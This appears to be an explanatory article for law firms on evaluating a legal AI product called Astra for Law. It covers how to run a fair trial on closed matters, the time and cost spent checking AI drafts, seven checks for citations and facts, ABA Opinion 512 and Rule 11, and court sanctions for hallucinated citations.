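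| Microsoft's Copilot for Legal | More than 20 legal skills inside software that lawyers already use | Launched only in October |

Harvey's advantage is the software around the model. OpenAI says lawyers can save preferences in Harvey's drafting tool, such as numbered lists or color coding by priority, and see them beside the sources and the draft. Harvey has also partnered with LexisNexis since June 2025, which gives customers with the right subscriptions access to LexisNexis's case law and citator. ChatGPT Enterprise may need several plugins and some custom work to match this.

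A firm that chooses Harvey or Legora only partly avoids depending on OpenAI. LawFuel's *Harvey Gets Harvey Specter. Legora Gets a Judge and a Law* (2026) put Harvey's value at $15.5 billion and Legora's at $5.6 billion, and noted that both built their businesses on models they don't own. The developers of those models now sell to law firms themselves, and could raise prices or keep their best features for their own products. Harvey can switch between models and now trains some of its own, which protects its customers better than a contract with one model's developer would.

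Anthropic released its first legal plugin, for work such as contract review, on January 30, 2026, and Claude can search CourtListener too. For research, the test scores give little reason to switch from Claude to Astra for Law. The case for switching is stronger for drafting from a large client file, where Claude Fable 5.2 had far more material hallucinations and cost over five times as much per task. But that test compared plain Claude with OpenAI's full legal configuration.

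CoCounsel's strength is content, and a firm that already pays for Westlaw may find it simpler to do research there and draft elsewhere. Microsoft's product will appeal to firms that mostly work on contracts in Word. Ambrogi (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, counted it as the fourth such launch by a large AI company in five months. OpenAI also competes in Word, and released its ChatGPT add-in to all customers the day it introduced Astra for Law.

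Requesting Astra for Law makes sense for a firm that already has ChatGPT Enterprise, because a small pilot costs little and the firm can keep its current research service. A firm without Enterprise has a weaker reason to switch, because it would have to pay for seats, new controls and staff training to get a product whose lead another company could erase within weeks. If it does switch, it should ask for a one-year contract and keep its playbooks, prompts and templates in ordinary files that it can take to another supplier.

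## Trying it on past matters and checking its work

A law firm can learn more about Astra for Law by testing it on a few dozen of its own closed matters than from any published score, as long as the firm defines a good answer before seeing the results and times the checking as well as the drafting. Even after a good result, lawyers will still have to check the tool's work. If 60 drafts contain no serious error, the true error rate could still be about 5%, and US courts hold the lawyer who signs a filing with a false citation responsible, whatever software produced it.

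### What users and studies report so far

Most early accounts come from companies that sell AI products, and they leave out the numbers a firm would need for comparison.

Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes one of the more detailed tests. Legora tested plain GPT-6 Astra, not Astra for Law, on a "financial-statement tie-out", which means checking every figure in a set of draft accounts against the supporting schedules and the previous year's accounts. Legora's agent went through 41 documents in a single run that took minutes. It found all four errors Legora had planted, including a £500,000 gap in the revenue note, and completed about 50 more checks than the previous model.

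The account leaves out how long an accountant or lawyer would have taken, how many correct figures the agent wrongly flagged, and whether the previous model had also found the four errors. Four errors is also a very small sample, since an agent that catches only 47% of such errors would still find all four about 5% of the time.

Legora reported that the new model did nearly 40% better than the old one on this workflow, but only about 3% better on average across all the tasks in Legora's benchmark. The 3% figure is more relevant to a firm that does little work with accounts.

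In a customer story that OpenAI published, Harvey described "substantial improvements" in formatting and in the use of context with GPT-6 Astra, but gave no figures to compare. OpenAI's November announcement has a section on how lawyers are using Astra for Law. OpenAI chose what to include, so the section is more useful for finding tasks to try than for judging how often the product fails. A firm that finds a story there persuasive should ask how long the same work took before and how many attempts went wrong.

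Independent reports on Astra for Law are scarce, and most comparisons of AI with lawyers don't test lawyers using AI. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* describes an early Vals AI study with seven legal tasks, six of which Harvey's assistant attempted. The control group was independent lawyers from Cognia Law, an outsourcing company. The study tested the AI tools and the lawyers separately, as did Vals AI's later research study, so neither measured how lawyers perform when they use the tools.

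Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues did measure that in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), a randomized trial with 127 law students. The students completed six legal tasks using no AI, OpenAI's o1-preview model, or Vincent AI, a legal research product. Productivity, meaning quality relative to time spent, rose significantly on five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and by 38% to 115% with Vincent AI. At the same quality, a 38% gain would cut the time spent by a little over a quarter, and a 140% gain by more than half.

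The students who used o1-preview also handed in work with some hallucinations, while those who used Vincent AI had about as many as those without AI. The tools are now two years old. More importantly, the trial counted only the time until the students handed in their work, not the hours a supervising lawyer would have spent checking it. A firm can include those hours in its own trial.

### Setting up a fair trial

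The firm should pick closed matters by a rule, such as every tenth one from the past two years in each practice area. If partners choose from memory, they will tend to choose the interesting ones. The firm also has to confirm that client agreements and court orders allow it to upload the files.

Matters that ended in a published court decision make poor tests, because Astra for Law's index may contain the decision and the system could find the answer there instead of working it out. Settled disputes, completed deals and internal advice are safer choices. Whoever runs the test should first remove the final memo and any later emails that reveal the conclusion.

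The old answer may also be out of date. Under a California statute that took effect in 2024, void noncompete agreements are unenforceable in the state no matter where the employee signed them. A memo the firm wrote about such an agreement in 2022 would now be incomplete, and a system that cited the new statute would look wrong when compared with that memo.

Two lawyers who know the area should write the rubric before anyone runs the system. Ten to fifteen requirements per task are probably enough. The lawyers should mark which failures are serious, meaning those that would mislead a client or a court if nobody caught them. Being able to mark these is the main advantage of a private rubric over a public one, because the all-pass rate counts every failure equally. If a draft makes a good point that the rubric missed, the graders can add it, but they must regrade every version before they learn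 which is which.

Four versions of the work answer four different questions:

| Version | What it helps the firm decide |
|---|---|
| Astra for Law's draft, unedited | How much repair its drafts need |
| The present AI tool's draft, unedited | Whether switching is worthwhile |
| A lawyer's work without AI | Whether either tool is better than current practice |
| A lawyer's finished work with Astra for Law | How much time the firm would really save |

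The lawyer's version should be new work by someone who never handled the matter. A partner has usually reviewed the original memo, which gives it an unfair advantage. The old time entries may also include phone calls and later revisions. Each lawyer should do some matters with AI and some without, but never the same matter both ways, because the second attempt would benefit from the first.

An assistant can then copy every version into the same template, remove product names and label the versions at random. Graders may still recognize AI prose, but if they write down which version they think a person wrote, the firm can check how often they were right.

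The firm should use the same instructions throughout, keep the first draft even if a second attempt would be better, and record the date, the model and the effort setting. It should also decide in advance what result would justify buying, such as saving one hour per memo with no more serious errors than its lawyers make.

### An invented example

Suppose a firm chooses 60 closed matters, 20 each from employment, commercial leasing and contract disputes. The details and results in this example are invented.

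One employment task asks whether the client can stop a former sales manager, who now lives in California, from joining a competitor. The file contains a noncompete agreement from 2019 and another from 2021 that replaced it. Part of the rubric looks like this:

| Requirement | Serious if missed? |
|---|---|
| Analyzes the 2021 agreement, not the one it replaced | Yes |
| Finds the 2024 California statute | Yes |
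| Explains what the client can still do to protect its trade secrets | Yes |
| Gives the date on which the manager resigned | No |
| Puts the conclusion in the first paragraph | No |

Astra for Law and the firm's current tool each draft all 60 memos. Lawyers without AI draft only 12, because 60 memos at seven and a half hours each would take 450 hours. The last column shows the highest true error rate consistent with each result at 95% confidence.

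| Version | Memos | Memos with a serious error | The true rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law | 60 | 3 | 12% |
| Present tool | 60 | 6 | 19% |
| Lawyer without AI | 12 | 0 | 22% |

The lawyers have the best record, but the upper limit on their error rate is also the highest, because 12 memos are too few to show that they rarely make serious errors. The gap between the two tools is also weak evidence that one is better. If they were equally good, a gap of three or more would arise by chance between 25% and 51% of the time, depending on how many memos both got wrong.

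Even a perfect record leaves a lot of room for error. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of 60 clean drafts in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. A firm that sees 60 clean drafts can therefore rule out rates much above 5%, but not 5% itself. A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of clean drafts:

| Drafts, none with a serious error | The true rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
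| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

For a firm that produces 400 such drafts a year, 5% would mean 20 with a serious error. The limit for each practice area in the example is 14%, since each has only 20 matters. Few firms can run a trial with 300 matters, so a realistic trial can show which kinds of mistakes the product makes and how long they take to fix, but it can't prove the product is safe to use unchecked.

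The trial should test the reviewers too. The firm can put one error in each of ten good drafts, such as a changed word in a quotation or an overruled case in place of a current one, then count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch only seven, the firm's checking is a bigger problem than its choice of software.

### How checking can cancel the time saved

Time saved on drafting is the easiest saving to notice but the least useful by itself. The hours below, also invented, cover one memo from the first instruction until a partner would be willing to send it.

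| Hours | Lawyer without AI | With AI, well-organized file | With AI, messy file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Checking | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Repairs | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Total | 7.5 | 4.5 | 8.0 |

The AI saves five and a half hours of drafting in both cases. Checking and repairs take two and a half hours with the well-organized file, so the firm saves three hours overall. They take six hours with the messy file, so the firm loses half an hour by using the AI.

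Checking a memo takes longer when AI wrote it, because the reviewer still has to read the cases and the file, which a lawyer who wrote the memo would already have done.

Even with a few bad drafts, the product would save the firm time overall on these figures, unless more than about 86% of its files were messy. The firm would save more by learning to recognize messy files and giving them to a lawyer from the start, which is a good reason to record the times for each matter instead of only an average.

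It also matters whose time the firm saves. Suppose an associate costs $300 an hour and does the drafting and repairs, while a partner costs $600 an hour and does the checking. The memo costs $2,550 without AI and $2,250 with AI and a well-organized file. The hours fall by 40%, but the cost falls by only 12%, because the partner's checking replaces some of the associate's drafting and costs twice as much per hour. The firm would save more if an associate did most of the checking.

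Shorter drafts also take less time to check. At ten minutes per authority, checking a memo takes an hour if it cites six authorities and over four hours if it cites 25. Asking Astra for Law to cite only the authorities the argument needs may save more time than using a faster model.

### Seven checks on a finished draft

The easiest checks come first, because there is no point in asking whether a case is still good law before finding out whether it exists. A working citation link helps only to confirm that the case exists.

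| Check | How a failure shows | What a working link can hide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The authority exists | A search finds nothing, or finds a different case at that citation | The link may open a real case that isn't the one cited |
| 2. The quotation is exact | The words don't appear in the opinion | An invented or altered quotation from a real case |
| 3. The authority supports the point | The passage concerns another issue, or comes from a dissent | A real case that stands for something else |
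| 4. It is still good law | A citator shows a reversal, or the statute has changed | An overruled case, which opens just like any other |
| 5. It binds this court | The decision comes from another state or a lower court | A persuasive case presented as binding |
| 6. The draft discloses contrary authority | A search for the other side's argument finds a binding case that the draft omits | Everything, because an omitted case has no link |
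| 7. The facts match the file | A date, amount or name differs from the source document | Any factual error, because the link leads only to the law |

To confirm that a cited case exists, a reviewer must check that its name, court, year, volume and page all belong to the same decision. Cited statutes must also be checked. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court and tribunal decisions about false AI output, records a November 2025 dispute, *Small Moves Canada v. Garner*, in which a lawyer relied on a "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act". The tribunal found that no such law exists. The name is believable because the province has a Fraudulent Conveyance Act.

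Software can do much of this first check. Charlotin offers a reference checker called PelAIkan, which in June 2026 was free for three documents a month. Descrybe's plugin, one of the ChatGPT plugins Ambrogi listed in September, gives access to American primary law and could serve as a second source. CourtListener is a less independent check, since Astra for Law's index takes its cases from there. It is best to open the second database directly, because a plugin's results go through the same model that wrote the draft. A case missing from one free database may still exist, so the reviewer should try another before calling it invented.

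To check a quotation, the reviewer can search the opinion for five or six distinctive words in a row, then compare the whole quotation with the original. A missing "not" or an unmarked omission can reverse the meaning.

Checking whether each authority supports the point it is cited for takes the longest, but it catches errors that software often misses. The reviewer has to read enough of the opinion to know who is speaking and what the court decided. In *Munir*, a British immigration case from November 2025, Charlotin counts one invented authority and four real ones that the lawyer misrepresented, so checking only whether the authorities existed would have missed four of the five problems.

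Products that search a legal database make this kind of error too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. Those tools are much older than Astra for Law, so the rates don't apply to it, but the findings show that giving a model real cases doesn't ensure that it describes them correctly.

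**Current law.** A citator's warning may concern a part of the opinion other than the one cited, so the reviewer has to read the later case that prompted it before dropping the earlier one. A case can also lack a warning even though a new statute has replaced its rule, because no court has yet noticed the change.

**Binding force.** The reviewer should write the deciding court next to each authority. In the dispute over leased trailers, a federal court's decision on Virginia leasing law wouldn't bind a Virginia state court, even though it might look stronger than a state court's decision. Most federal appeals courts don't treat their unpublished opinions as binding.

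One way to look for contrary authority is to start a new chat, ask for the other side's best argument, and compare the authorities cited in the two chats. The reviewer should also search without AI, because the same model may miss the same case twice. Lawyers must disclose contrary authority only if it is binding, but a good lawyer will usually also address persuasive cases that the judge is likely to find.

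The reviewer should trace every date, amount, name and contract quotation in Astra's work to a page in the file. Unsourced statements are harder to notice than wrong ones, so it helps to highlight each factual sentence once its source is found. Any factual sentence left unhighlighted is an inference or an invention. Someone who knows the file can do this while another person checks the law.

### The duty to check

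The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 applies existing ethics rules to lawyers' use of AI tools. A lawyer who relies on AI output without an appropriate degree of independent checking may violate the rule on competence, even if no one is harmed. How much checking is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, and each state enforces its own rules.

The opinion lets a lawyer check less when past experience gives a reasonable basis for relying on the tool. In its example, a lawyer reviewing a large set of contracts may not need to read every one by hand after testing the tool on a smaller set and comparing its summaries with the documents. The trial described above could provide such a basis.

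An article in National Law Review calls the guidance wrong for case-law research. Vendors keep changing their models and safeguards, so a lawyer's experience with a tool last week may not predict how reliable it is today. After OpenAI's November update, for example, a firm that had tested Astra for Law in September would have had to test it again.

The objection is convincing for citations, which are few enough to check one by one and can lead to sanctions if they are false. It is less convincing for summaries of 5,000 leases, where the alternative to sampling is often to leave most of them unread. For that work, a firm could rerun about 15 of its trial matters after every update and go back to full checking if the results get worse.

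Under Opinion 512, a lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for the time actually spent, and generally can't charge a client for learning to use the tool. If a memo takes four and a half hours instead of seven and a half, the client saves three hours of fees, unless the firm charges a fixed fee.

Court filings carry a stricter duty. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs or files a paper certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims, and that the factual claims have evidence or will likely have it. The lawyer who signs is responsible even if a colleague used the AI, and the firm normally is too. An opponent who wants sanctions must first allow 21 days to correct the filing, but a judge can act without waiting.

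Some states are adding rules about citations. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 rule change, apparently in Florida, that requires filers to verify that the authorities in their filings "exist and are accurately cited".

### What courts do when lawyers don't check

Three American decisions from 2025 show the range of errors and penalties:

| Case | AI tools | Error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lacey v. State Farm*, federal court in California, May | CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini | About nine of 27 citations were wrong, and at least two authorities didn't exist | $31,100, and the briefs struck out |
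| *Johnson v. Dunn*, federal court in Alabama, July | ChatGPT | Invented citations in two motions | Public reprimand for three lawyers, removal from the case and referral to the state bar |
| *Noland v. Land of the Free*, California appeals court, September | ChatGPT | 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were invented | $10,000 |

*Lacey* matters most to a firm considering a specialized product, because two of the three tools were made for legal research. The order doesn't establish which tool produced the false citations. One lawyer used the tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who turned it into a brief without checking the citations. The special master, a lawyer the court had appointed to handle the dispute, wrote that the brief had nearly persuaded him before he looked up the cases.

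In *Johnson*, the judge punished two lawyers who hadn't used ChatGPT themselves but whose names were on the motions. She did not punish their firm, which had a policy on AI and responded quickly. So a written policy may protect a firm but not the partner who signs.

The lawyer in *Noland* had written the brief himself and used ChatGPT only to improve the writing. He then ran the text through other AI programs to look for errors, but did not read it again before filing. A lawyer who asks Astra for Law to polish an already checked brief should therefore compare the two versions and repeat the citation checks on anything that changed. The court also refused to award the other side legal fees, partly because its lawyers hadn't noticed the invented quotations either, so lawyers should run the first three checks on their opponents' briefs as well as their own.

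Such cases have become common. Charlotin's database had 116 in May 2025, according to Willison (2025). It had about 712 by the end of that year, and courts had written about 90% of those decisions in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The count reached 1,545 on June 4, 2026, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). It grew by about five cases a day from January to early June, and at that pace it would have reached roughly 2,500 by early December.

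The count is worldwide and includes many people who represented themselves, so it doesn't measure how many lawyers were careless. Stanford CIS, a research center at Stanford Law School, published an analysis of the American cases that left those people out for this reason. The database also can't be used to work out how often legal research with AI goes wrong, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. A false citation also enters the count only after someone catches it and a court writes about it.
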